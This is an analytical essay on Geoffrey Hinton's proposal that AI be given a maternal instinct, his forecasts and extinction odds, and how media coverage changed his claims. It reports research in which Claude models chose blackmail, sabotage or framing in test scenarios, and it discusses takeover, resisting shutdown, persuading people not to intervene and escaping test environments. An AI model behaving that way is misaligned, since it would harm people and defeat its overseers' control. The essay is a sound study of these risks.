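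Hinton told Zhao that evolution had put enormous effort into maternal instinct, and that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. Mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants, so natural selection favored those who cared for them. Developers can also select for care, but they have to judge it by what they can observe. A machine trained to make the crying stop could learn to sedate the baby instead of feeding it.

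Maternal care is partly hormonal, but experiments on rats suggest that a machine's lack of hormones is a less serious obstacle than it seems. A female rat that has never been pregnant usually avoids or ignores newborn pups. In the 1960s the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt found that after living with pups for about a week, most such females began to retrieve, lick and crouch over them, and so did males. The hormones of pregnancy make the response almost immediate, but experience can produce something similar without them, and a machine would need only the behaviour and whatever sustains it.

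The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) and *Mothers and Others* (2009) that a human mother's commitment to her baby depends on her circumstances, above all on how much help she can expect from relatives and others. In parts of eighteenth-century Europe, poor mothers left very large numbers of babies at foundling homes, and most of those babies died. If care that evolved over millions of years can fail under hardship, developers can't assume that care trained into a machine over a few months will persist in conditions the training didn't cover.

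Children also grow up, and a good mother wants them to. People would not catch up with a superintelligence, so they would always be babies in this relationship. Research in nursing homes suggests that this could be bad for them even if the care was kind. In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin told residents on one floor of a home that they were responsible for their own lives, and let them choose a plant to look after. They told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy, and the staff watered those residents' plants. Three weeks later, ratings showed that 93% of the first group had improved, while 71% of the second had become weaker. The study was small and compared two floors of one building, but later research on baby talk is consistent with it. Kristine Williams and colleagues (2009) found that residents with dementia resisted care about twice as often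 when nurses spoke to them as if they were small children.

Hinton could reply that a mother who wants her children to be happy leaves them as much freedom as they can use. That is a better target than safety alone, but it is harder to specify, and the machine would decide how much freedom people can use.

### Objections to the proposal

Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, rejects the comparison. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she told CNN in a report reprinted by Fanatical Futurist (2025). The Digital Speaker's *The Godfather of AI Says Obedience Won’t Save Us* summarises her alternative as human-centred AI that protects people's dignity and agency. At the same conference, Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive of OpenAI, called for people and AI to collaborate.

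Hinton's remark about being replaced is in effect his answer to both. He thinks being replaced would be worse than living as a baby, though he doesn't think a baby's life is dignified. His reply works if he is right that people can't keep control of much smarter machines. If they can, Li has the better case, because nobody should accept permanent dependence unnecessarily.

LeCun mainly objected to the idea that Hinton's goal was new. He wrote on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of his own plan for machines with designed objectives. He named empathy and submission to people as the plan's two main guardrails and compared them to instincts in animals. The two men agree about empathy, but Hinton had already rejected submission at Ai4 because a smarter machine would get around it. That argument assumes the machine would want to. If LeCun could build in a wish to obey, the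 machine would have no more reason to escape it than the mother in Hinton's analogy has to drop her instinct to care for her baby. Hinton needs some reason to think that care is easier to build in than obedience, or safer if it is slightly wrong. The mother and baby are only weak evidence that care is easier to build in.

Rogelberg described the plan as giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity", and feminist writing on motherhood offers a reason to distrust that. The philosopher Sara Ruddick argued in *Maternal Thinking* (1989) that mothering is work that requires thought and judgement, and that men can do it too. In her account, a mother has to keep her child alive, help it grow and prepare it to be accepted by other people. Calling this an instinct hides the effort it takes and the resentment and exhaustion that mothers feel. *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial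 Intelligence* (2019) draws on Alexis Pauline Gumbs, who describes mothering as a way to "unlearn domination" by refusing to dominate children, which implies that a good mother learns not to use the power she has over a child.

Hinton partly accepts the first of these points. zhangxinyue (2025) reports him saying at Ai4 that mothers care because of social pressure as well as biology. But social pressure works because other adults can shame or punish a neglectful mother. People would have no such power over a superintelligence, although other AI systems might.

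Many critics complain that Hinton has named a goal without a method, and he agrees. At Ai4 he said he didn't know how to achieve it technically and that researchers urgently needed to find out. Evolution's success shows that a more capable brain can care about a less capable one, but it doesn't give engineers a procedure. When asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, Hinton answered "Not really". AI companies have since done relevant work under other names.

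### Training a model to behave well

Anthropic has tried to train better behavior into the kind of model that used blackmail in its earlier tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in three kinds of fictional scenario, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training.

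| Extra training | Share of bad choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations advising people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the right behaviour in situations very like the test, but training on them barely helped. More surprisingly, training on the conversations in the last row carried over to scenarios in which the AI had its own decision to make and tools to act with. In those conversations, the AI had neither. It only advised a person who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. This training used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the large set of scenarios.

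The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. To make the advice, Claude wrote an answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of bad choices rose back to 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits also lasted through a later stage of training by reward.

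This is the best evidence so far that developers can train something like concern for others in one setting and see it appear in another, but it is far from a maternal instinct. In the example that Kutasov and colleagues print, the trained model considers the engineer's privacy, but it refuses to blackmail him mostly because the company has legitimately decided to shut it down. The most effective scenario training was based on a text that instructed the model to leave final decisions to people. The training therefore instilled respect for human authority along with decency, and Hinton expects a superintelligence to outgrow that respect.

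The good behaviour also depended partly on the identity the model adopted. Sonnet 4 behaved noticeably worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, whereas a mother's care for her baby doesn't depend on what people call her. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked for Claude's views and for their own.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to fix ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But each fault already had a test that could score it, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a machine cares about people.

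Lindsey is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts, both from Anthropic, are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had also found that training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score but not the model's conduct in broader audits. Their better methods did improve conduct in those audits, but Lindsey was writing after the incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems. He also warned that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so a developer who reads a model's reasoning to see whether it cares about people will learn less from each generation.

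### A small world with a mother in it

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tests the idea directly, though in a very simple simulation. Balogh first reverses the roles, arguing that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. One network, the mother, teaches another to care about third parties and then leaves.

In this world people become thirsty and ask for water. The child network must serve them within two steps, but it also earns a reward for a task of its own. Sometimes the water is poisoned. An action gets a grade of 1 if it does no harm, 0.2 if a request goes unanswered and 0 if someone is poisoned. The child learns to grade each action by both the harm it does at once and the harm it makes unavoidable later. Suppose someone has asked for water, the water is poisoned and two steps remain.

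| Action | Immediate grade | Grade including what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 |
| Do a fast version of its own task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

The child's own task looks harmless, but doing it leaves too little time to replace the water and then serve it. A veto blocks any action graded below 0.5 when a better one is available, so here the child can only replace the water. After the mother had left, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 trial episodes, even when the child's own task became much more rewarding.

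Balogh also proved that a network rewarded only for its own success learns the same behaviour even if someone relabels which outcomes count as harm. Care therefore has to come from outside that reward. It isn't enough for the child to multiply each action's grade by its reward, because a harmful action with a grade of 0.2 and a reward of 100 would score 20 and beat a harmless one with a reward of 3. A veto would block the harmful action however large its reward.

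The simulation supports Hinton's view that care and capability can be separate, at least in a world with 27 kinds of situation and a fixed definition of harm. It leaves open his more important claim, that a caring machine would choose to keep its care. The child can't remove its veto because Balogh protected it, which makes the mechanism closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a mother's love. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would want to remove it.

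One of Balogh's side results is relevant to the work with real models. A mother network that learned only from situations the child was getting into at the time had an error of about one in a million in those situations, but 13 to 27% across all possible situations. A developer who tested the network only on the situations it had learned from would have thought it nearly perfect.

### Results that would count for or against it

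A test of whether models care about people would need to separate care from obedience. Researchers could train one set of models to follow rules about people's welfare and another to reason about what people need, then put both in situations that the rules don't cover or where following an instruction would hurt someone outside the conversation. They could include a competent adult who refuses help, because a model that overrides the refusal has learned to protect people but not to respect them.

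As a next step, researchers could let each model choose whether its successor is trained to care about people. They could ask the model to design the successor's training and reward it only for how well the successor performs on other tasks. If the models that cared kept giving up reward to pass their care on, even with no sign that anyone was watching, that would support Hinton's claim that AI mothers would keep the instinct. If they stopped as soon as it lowered their reward, that would be strong evidence against his claim.

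No experiment on today's models would satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, but researchers could repeat the tests on increasingly capable models. If care became less reliable as ability rose, that would suggest the proposal is less likely to work on the more capable systems it is meant for.

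## Hinton's dates and odds against the record

How long researchers have for such tests depends on when machines become more intelligent than people. Hinton has been publicly guessing at the date since early 2023, and he has also put odds on a catastrophe. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that every one of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, which is true of the best-known one.

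### Radiologists

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. He reasoned that a network could get far more experience than a person, which is also part of his later case for digital intelligence.

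American hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that diagnostic radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year and that vacancies were also at record levels. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage would have been much worse. Hinton told Steve Lohr of the *New York Times*, for *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

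That defence is partly fair. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and cut the reading work by 44%. But radiologists still read the scans in that trial, and reading scans is only part of their job. Hinton based his advice about the whole profession on a forecast about that one skill.

### The forecasts since 2023

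His forecasts about intelligence in general began with a CBS interview published on 25 March 2023, in which he also called human extinction "not inconceivable". He said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less and wouldn't completely rule out five. On 3 May he posted an estimate of 5 to 20 years for digital intelligence to overtake people. That October he told *60 Minutes* that AI might well reason better than people in five years.

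Puresource News, an unsigned site and so a weak source, has Hinton predicting at a New York conference around the start of June 2026 that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. 虎嗅 summarised a podcast of 6 October in which he thought plumbing would be a decent job for another ten years or so. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* interview in which he forecast an AI "Chernobyl", meaning an attack on the energy supply, by AI acting alone or for someone else, that brings down power grids or the financial system for an extended period. He thought people could recover from it.

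| When and where | Forecast | Runs out | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016, Toronto | "People should stop training radiologists now"; AI better "within five years", perhaps ten | 2021, or 2026 | Wrong |
| March 2023, CBS | General-purpose AI: "it may be 20 years or less" | 2043 | Open |
| May 2023, online post | "5 to 20 years but without much confidence" | 2043 | Open |
| October 2023, *60 Minutes* | In five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us" | October 2028 | Open; already right for much of mathematics |
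| About June 2026, New York (Puresource News) | AI passes the best mathematicians within a decade | 2036 | Open, and looking slow |
| October 2026, podcast (虎嗅) | Plumbing fairly safe for about ten years | About 2036 | Open |
| November 2026, *Guardian* (Landymore) | "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" | End of 2027 | Open |
| November 2026, *Firing Line* (观察者网, in translation) | Superintelligence possible within the next few years | About 2030 | Open |

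Only one of Hinton's forecasts has passed its date, and it did not come true. One forecast is too few to judge his accuracy, and his hedges would make that difficult anyway, since saying that something "may well" happen is compatible with it not happening.

In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that he had once put a possible disaster 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now ten or fewer, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report of the interview. The passage of time alone would have reduced his March 2023 estimate of 20 years to about 16. He has cut it by much more than that, and every revision has been downward, which suggests that his earlier estimates were too long. He made the opposite error with radiologists, predicting their replacement too early. A hospital has to approve, buy, insure and trust a system before it replaces anybody, and this can take many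 years after the system is good enough. Those delays don't apply to an agent that breaks out of a test environment.

In the October podcast, Hinton said that perhaps only one or two years were left. 虎嗅 points out that he meant the time left to prepare regulation and safety tests, and was not predicting that people would be dead by then.

### What AI could do by December 2026

The Riemann hypothesis was one of several famous problems solved that autumn. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. In November, as Andreas Maier reported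 in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), an AI-generated proof determined the number of steps needed to multiply very large grids of numbers. Many researchers had expected a different answer.

AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had relied on for years to show that other problems are hard. The hypothesis was that any general method for solving 3-SAT, the puzzle of choosing true or false for many statements so that a list of simple conditions all hold, must take exponentially long. Anthropic (October 2026) said in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of a faster method with no human input. This weakens Marcus's point that the system behind the Riemann proof needed months of guidance, but it doesn't affect his point about checking, because a computer can check this result too.

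AI scores on benchmarks have also risen quickly. FrontierMath's hardest tier consists of problems meant to be difficult even for specialists. The best AI score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025, and 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. In March 2026, people could solve all of them and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize, which runs the test, as confirming that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

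OpenAI's models were overturning accepted views in mathematics, but their record on ordinary work was less consistent. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without help. In October, they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for serving models to users.

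In the October podcast, Hinton described using GPT to revisit the wake-sleep algorithm, a way of training networks that he had worked on thirty years earlier. He had decided himself that the algorithm was worth another look, and he gave GPT a half-formed idea about it. The model found a fault in the idea, proposed an experiment, ran it on a small data set and then on a larger one, and had results within minutes, where a graduate student would once have taken a week.

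This supports much of his first conclusion. On problems where a computer can check the answer, the best systems now do things that no person had managed. On *Firing Line*, in 观察者网's translation, he said that they were already better than almost all mathematicians, and that most professional mathematicians now expect AI to create branches of mathematics that people can't understand within ten years at the latest. It is not yet true that digital intelligence surpasses people at nearly everything, but the success rate on research tasks doubled in seven months, so it would be rash to put much weight on the remaining failures.

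The results can't show that Hinton was right about the cause. Developers were already training networks by backpropagation and averaging the gradients of many copies well before 2023, so something else must account for much of the change since then. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Candidates include training by reward on checkable problems and having models generate longer reasoning before they answer. Someone who believed that brains learn far better than machines could have made the same forecasts by expecting companies to make up for a poor learning method with data and chips.

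Pooling what many copies learn certainly helped, since training a large model with one copy would take decades. But measuring how much of the lead over people comes from pooling, and how much from backpropagation, would require removing each in turn, and nobody has built a frontier model without them. The comparison with brains also lacks an account of how the brain works. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, Hinton recalled dreaming of a Nobel Prize for explaining the brain and said, "I didn't figure out how the brain works, but I won one anyway."

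### Where 10 to 20 percent comes from

Hinton has given similar odds for several different events, but people usually quote them as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades.

In 2023 Hinton put the chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences at about 10%, according to a history of the figure in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* by the Chinese technology commentator 字母榜 (2026). When the BBC's *Today* programme asked him in December 2024 whether he had changed his mind, he said not really, and gave a range of 10 to 20%. Sajid Javid, a former chancellor who was in the studio, remarked that Hinton's estimate was going up. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) reported the 10 to 20% as the chance of extinction within three decades.

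A few months later, on American television, he gave the same range for machines taking control, an outcome people might survive. Fortune quotes him as calling it a "wild guess", but he said the chance was very likely above 1% and below 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. In July 2025 he gave another combination, according to Digital Watch's session summary.

| When | Odds | Event | Period |
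|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (字母榜) | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences | Not given |
| December 2024 (Protothema) | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years |
| Spring 2025 (Fortune) | 10–20% | AI takes control | Not given |
| July 2025 (Digital Watch) | 20% | Catastrophic harm | 20 years |
| September 2026 (凤凰网科技) | About 10% | AI kills everyone | 10 years |

The September figure came from Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and had said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Asked about this on *Newsnight*, Hinton said that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that only 1% would be silly, and that nobody knew how to work it out. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as also seeing, that week, a "meaningful risk" of irreversible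 loss of control "in the very near term".

These numbers don't quite fit together if the risk is steady. A 10% risk in each decade comes to about 27% over three decades, which is above Hinton's usual range. Spread evenly, a risk of 10 to 20% over thirty years would be only about 3 to 7% in the first ten. So the *Newsnight* answer means either that he has raised his estimate or that he now expects most of the danger to come early, which would fit his shorter timelines.

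Hinton has never offered a calculation for his figure of 10 to 20%. On *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025 he said it was "just gut", based on the thought that people are still the ones building these systems and are fairly ingenious. In a recorded question session in 2024 he said that his own view was that the risk was above 50%, but that people he knew thought it lower, and 10 to 20% took their opinions into account. Averaging in this way is sensible when informed people disagree, but it means the figure reflects his technical argument less than most people who quote it suppose.

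### The 1 percent in El País

On 21 October 2026, Alpañés (2026) reported from Tenerife, where Hinton was attending the Starmus science festival. The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* quotes him as saying, "I'm not a doomer. I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us."

Six weeks earlier he had called a figure of only 1% silly. The headline doesn't establish that he has since lowered his odds, because it gives no period and doesn't make clear whether he meant AI acting for itself or AI in anyone's hands. If both answers concern the same event and the same period, he cut his estimate about tenfold. But the period alone could account for the difference, since a chance of 1% a year comes to just under 10% over ten years. He might also have been giving a lower limit, as he did on American television in 2025. There is no evidence that he meant either of these, but the headline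 doesn't rule them out, so its figure can't go in the table beside the others as though it measured the same thing.

Landymore reports that Hinton also told the *Guardian* in November that he wasn't a doomer. That label fits someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is nearly certain, but all the odds Hinton has given make survival more likely than disaster.

### Huang's charge

Huang criticized Hinton on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast, saying "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," and calling the 10 to 20% figure "not grounded on science". According to 字母榜, he also said that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist says it, and put the chance of AI destroying humanity at zero.

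Hinton answered in the *Guardian* in October that he wasn't predicting anything specific and only wanted to convey that the risk was serious. Constantin reports him saying that someone who heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing wouldn't board it. Hinton also accepted that nobody can assess the risk scientifically, because nothing like it has happened before. He said everyone relies on gut feelings, which tend to match their financial interests.

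The first half of the charge is false. Most of the forecasts haven't run out, and those about capability have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Huang is also an odd person to make the charge, because one of Hinton's predictions turned out very well for him. Hinton later recalled to the *New Yorker* that in 2009 he told a conference of machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia's graphics cards.

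He is right that Hinton's odds have no scientific basis, in the sense of a measured frequency or a tested model, and Hinton doesn't dispute this. But the same objection applies at least as strongly to an estimate of zero, because it takes more knowledge to say that something cannot happen than to say that it might.

More careful methods haven't settled the matter either. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave 3%. Both figures are far below Hinton's estimate. But the first group also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July of that year, so their record on other subjects evidently didn't help them much with AI. More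 recently, a *Lancet* commission of 35 experts, which 字母榜 also describes, placed malicious use of AI beside nuclear conflict at the top of its list of threats to human health up to 2100, but called such events unlikely.

Hinton's bus analogy is sound as a point about decisions, because nobody needs to know whether the chance of a crash is 10% or 20% to decide not to board. Most people would refuse at 1%. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so even the El País figure would justify considerable caution.

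The comparison is weaker as a defence of the number. A bus company has crash records, and a passenger who is told the risk is 10% assumes that somebody has looked at them. If a guess were enough, anybody could stop any technology by guessing 10%. The passenger can also easily take the next bus, whereas Hinton thinks AI is too useful in medicine and science for people to give it up. In practice he wants AI systems to be inspected before release, and on this point Huang is closer to him than their quarrel suggests. Constantin notes that, in the same podcast, Huang said AI laboratories that lack control of their systems should not ship them.

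## What was lost between the lecture and the headline

Huang could dismiss Hinton's odds in a sentence because they are just a number. Hinton's reasons take only a little longer to explain. His abstract for MIT covers digital hardware, pooling, backpropagation, immortality and control in one paragraph, and the Romanes Lecture, which Gardels urges readers to watch, lasted 36 minutes. A television interview has room for the main points, so lack of time can't explain all the omissions in the shorter versions.

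### The *60 Minutes* broadcast

Scott Pelley interviewed Hinton for the American programme *60 Minutes*. CBS broadcast the interview on 8 October 2023 and an updated version the next year. The interview lasts 13 minutes, and some of that time was spent on football-playing robots, a very short story by Google's chatbot Bard, Hinton's father's beetles and the house-painting riddle.

The transcript CBS News published includes Hinton's comparison of a chatbot's connections with a brain's. It also includes his warning that machines will manipulate people, drawing on everything they will have read. He explains well why nobody fully understands these systems: people designed only the learning algorithm, which he says is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution".

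Neither the pooling of knowledge nor immortality appears in the transcript. Only these two points depend on the machine being digital, so without them Hinton's argument is about intelligent machines in general. He had described pooling to the BBC in May and would explain it again in Toronto later in October, so he may well have mentioned it to Pelley too. Only the uncut recording would show whether he left it out or an editor removed it.

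It was Pelley who explained how networks learn, using the example of robots that had taught themselves to play football at Google's London laboratory. When a robot scores, he said, a message goes back down through the layers saying "that pathway was right". Correct connections get stronger, wrong ones get weaker, and the machine teaches itself by trial and error. This is a reasonable sketch of learning from reward, but Pelley presented it as how AI learns in general.

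Backpropagation works out a separate correction for each connection instead of sending back a signal that the answer was right or wrong. A wrong answer can mean that connections should get stronger. In the earlier chain of three units, the output was 0.325 and the correct answer was 1. If the correct answer had been 0, the output would still have been wrong, but the update would have strengthened both connections, from 0.5 to about 0.53 and from −1 to about −1.05. Pelley's explanation therefore described machines as learning in a way that Hinton considers too slow for large networks.

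In the CBS transcript of the 60 Minutes interview, Pelley says to Hinton, "You think these AI systems are better at learning than the human mind." Hinton answers, "I think they may be, yes." The strong claim was Pelley's, and Hinton agreed only tentatively. He was more cautious here than in his lectures. In his abstract for a Toronto lecture that month, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, he wrote that digital computation was "probably far better" at acquiring knowledge.

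The edited broadcast preserved Hinton's hedges better than his reasons. He told Pelley that a takeover was "a possibility" and that his main message was "enormous uncertainty". When Pelley asked why machines would want to take over, Hinton gave no reason. "I'm not saying it will happen," he replied, and added that it wasn't clear people could stop them ever wanting to. On another American programme in May, he had explained the motive in terms of subgoals, using the example of the traveller who needs a taxi, but the broadcast doesn't mention subgoals.

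### What others took from the broadcast

*The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, the CBS News article accompanying the interview, reports Hinton as saying that AI "may already be better at learning than the human mind", which keeps his "may" but adds "already". It also quotes a remark that isn't in the transcript, that people should feel a lot of awe and "a little tiny bit of dread". CBS titled a short clip *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly*. Hinton said "might take over" without that condition, and he had told Pelley that he couldn't see any path that guaranteed safety, so the title is more reassuring than he was.

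*Fortune* changed the meaning in the other direction. Hinton had said that machines "will be able to manipulate people", but the headline of Hogg (2023), *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, turns this ability into a forecast. In the article itself, Hogg writes that AI "could" learn to do this. He also writes that a chatbot's connections "likely" hold much more knowledge than a person's, which Hinton had stated as fact, but he leaves out the conclusion Hinton drew from it, that machines have a better way of learning. Hogg writes that Hinton helped to build Bard, whereas Pelley had said only that some of Hinton's research led to chatbots like it.

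Hinton's own university ran an article headlined *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI*. He had said that "it may be we look back" on the present as a turning point. The university quoted "turning point" accurately but replaced "it may be" with "is" in the headline, though the article quotes his remark about uncertainty in full.

The table compares the lectures with the broadcast and with the coverage that followed it.

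| Claim in the lectures | In the broadcast | In the coverage of the broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Digital systems are "probably far better" than brains at acquiring knowledge | Claim and hedge kept; the only reason is the number of connections | Claim, hedge and that one reason kept (CBS News) |
| They "may soon be much more intelligent than us" | Claim and hedge kept, though he also agreed, without a hedge, that people would be the second most intelligent beings; no reason given | Claim kept; hedge lost in "will soon become smarter" (Hogg) |
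| Copies pool what they learn | Missing | Missing |
| Stored weights make a model immortal | Missing | Missing |
| Language models understand what they say | Claim and reason kept; Hinton used no hedge | Claim kept; reason lost (University of Toronto) |
| A superintelligence might take control | Claim and hedge kept; reason missing | Claim and hedge kept; a condition added (CBS News clip) |
| It could persuade people not to stop it | Claim and reason kept; Hinton used no hedge | Claim strengthened in the headline; reason kept in the text (Hogg) |

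### "Not inconceivable"

Hinton had spoken to CBS about extinction six months earlier, in an interview with Brook Silva-Braga that CBS (2023) dates to 25 March. Nearly 28 minutes in, Silva-Braga asked what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity" and whether they could put a number on it. He told Hinton he was free to laugh the question off.

Hinton laughed and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent". Then he said, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." But he went on to say that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't wipe them out, and that he worried about a political system in which "it needs everybody to be sensible". Just before this, he had said he thought Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons as soon as he had them.

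Many news stories reported only that Hinton found it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. The quotation is accurate and hedged, since calling something conceivable is about the weakest claim anyone can make about it. But the stories left out his reason, which was that he worried about whether governments would behave sensibly. Without that context, the phrase sounds like a judgement about the machines. It also sounds like an estimate, although he had just used a joke to avoid giving one.

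Hinton had worries beyond politics. Silva-Braga had also asked whether he shared the concern that nobody knows what a much smarter system would do, and Hinton said, "I do a bit." A headline about dangerous machines would have had some basis in the interview, but much less than the word "humanity" suggests.

### Leaving Google

Cade Metz broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google in the *New York Times* on 1 May 2023. Both men say Hinton left to speak freely about the risks of AI, but Metz also wrote that Hinton hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. Hinton posted a correction the same day, saying Metz had implied that he left to criticise Google, when he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that the company had acted very responsibly.

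Hinton was objecting to the implication that he had resigned to criticise his employer, not to a false sentence, and a reader could easily miss the difference. The distinction matters because an employer could answer such criticism by behaving better, but Hinton was saying that the technology would be dangerous even in the hands of a responsible company.

Metz also wrote that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work. At a conference that week, Hinton said Metz had tried hard to get him to express regret, and that he had eventually admitted to slight regrets. Later writers left out that the regrets were slight. In February 2024 the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported, in *"Godfather of AI" gives lecture on AI and its risks*, that he had told the *Times* he regretted how advanced AI had become and his own role in it. Gardels wrote of regret over "much of his life's work". By then Hinton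 had told Pelley that he had no regrets.

Other outlets shortened his reasons for leaving Google without distorting them. Amanpour & Co.'s *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* says he left to speak freely and make people aware of the risks. A podcast description on Anghami's *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* gives the same reason and adds that, at 75, he found programming "annoying". PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* attributes his departure to "his worries about what AI could eventually lead to". That wording makes his departure sound more like a protest, but it correctly presents his worry as being about AI, not Google.

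The idea that Hinton was a whistleblower comes partly from Hinton himself. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, the presenter, Brooke Gladstone, says that he left Google "specifically so that he could", and a recording of Hinton completes her sentence with "Blow the whistle and say, we should worry seriously". The edit leaves out what he was responding to. A whistleblower usually exposes an employer's wrongdoing, and by his own account Hinton had none to expose.

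### The *Atlantic* interview of September 2026

Hinton gave the *Atlantic* a long interview in September 2026, and Ma reported it for *Fortune*. According to the headline, he "explains how humanity could end". The headline also included his warning that, even without a bad actor, AI "may derive subgoals" that make it want to get rid of people. This is unusually complete for a headline because it includes the claim, the word "may" and the reason.

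The headline leaves out everything hopeful in the interview, although Ma's article covers much of it, including Hinton's point that a really smart AI would cut carbon dioxide without getting rid of people. He didn't think that more intelligence always meant more danger. If a machine were more intelligent and mainly concerned with people's well-being, he said, "then maybe we're safer". He also wanted the government to have independent evaluators test models, and compared regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. The *Atlantic*'s web address for the interview contains the words "what the godfather of AI thinks we should do", which describe a different part of the conversation.

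The same thing had happened with a speech Hinton gave to state legislators in Chicago in August. The web address of the host organisation's report describes him as warning about AI's perils and praising its promise. *Engineer Who Helped Create AI Says 'We're Toast'* (Oliveto, 2026) covered the speech for the technology site SlashGear. The headline continues "If It Gets Smarter Than Humans", and in the article Oliveto quotes Hinton as saying that nobody knows what the future will be like.

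Two months later, IBTimes UK published *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), whose headline adds "Unless Robots Are Taught To 'Care About Us'". This October headline is much closer to his view. Hinton expects AI to become smarter than people, so the "if" in the August headline hardly qualifies the claim for him. The "unless" gives the exception he has argued for since 2025.

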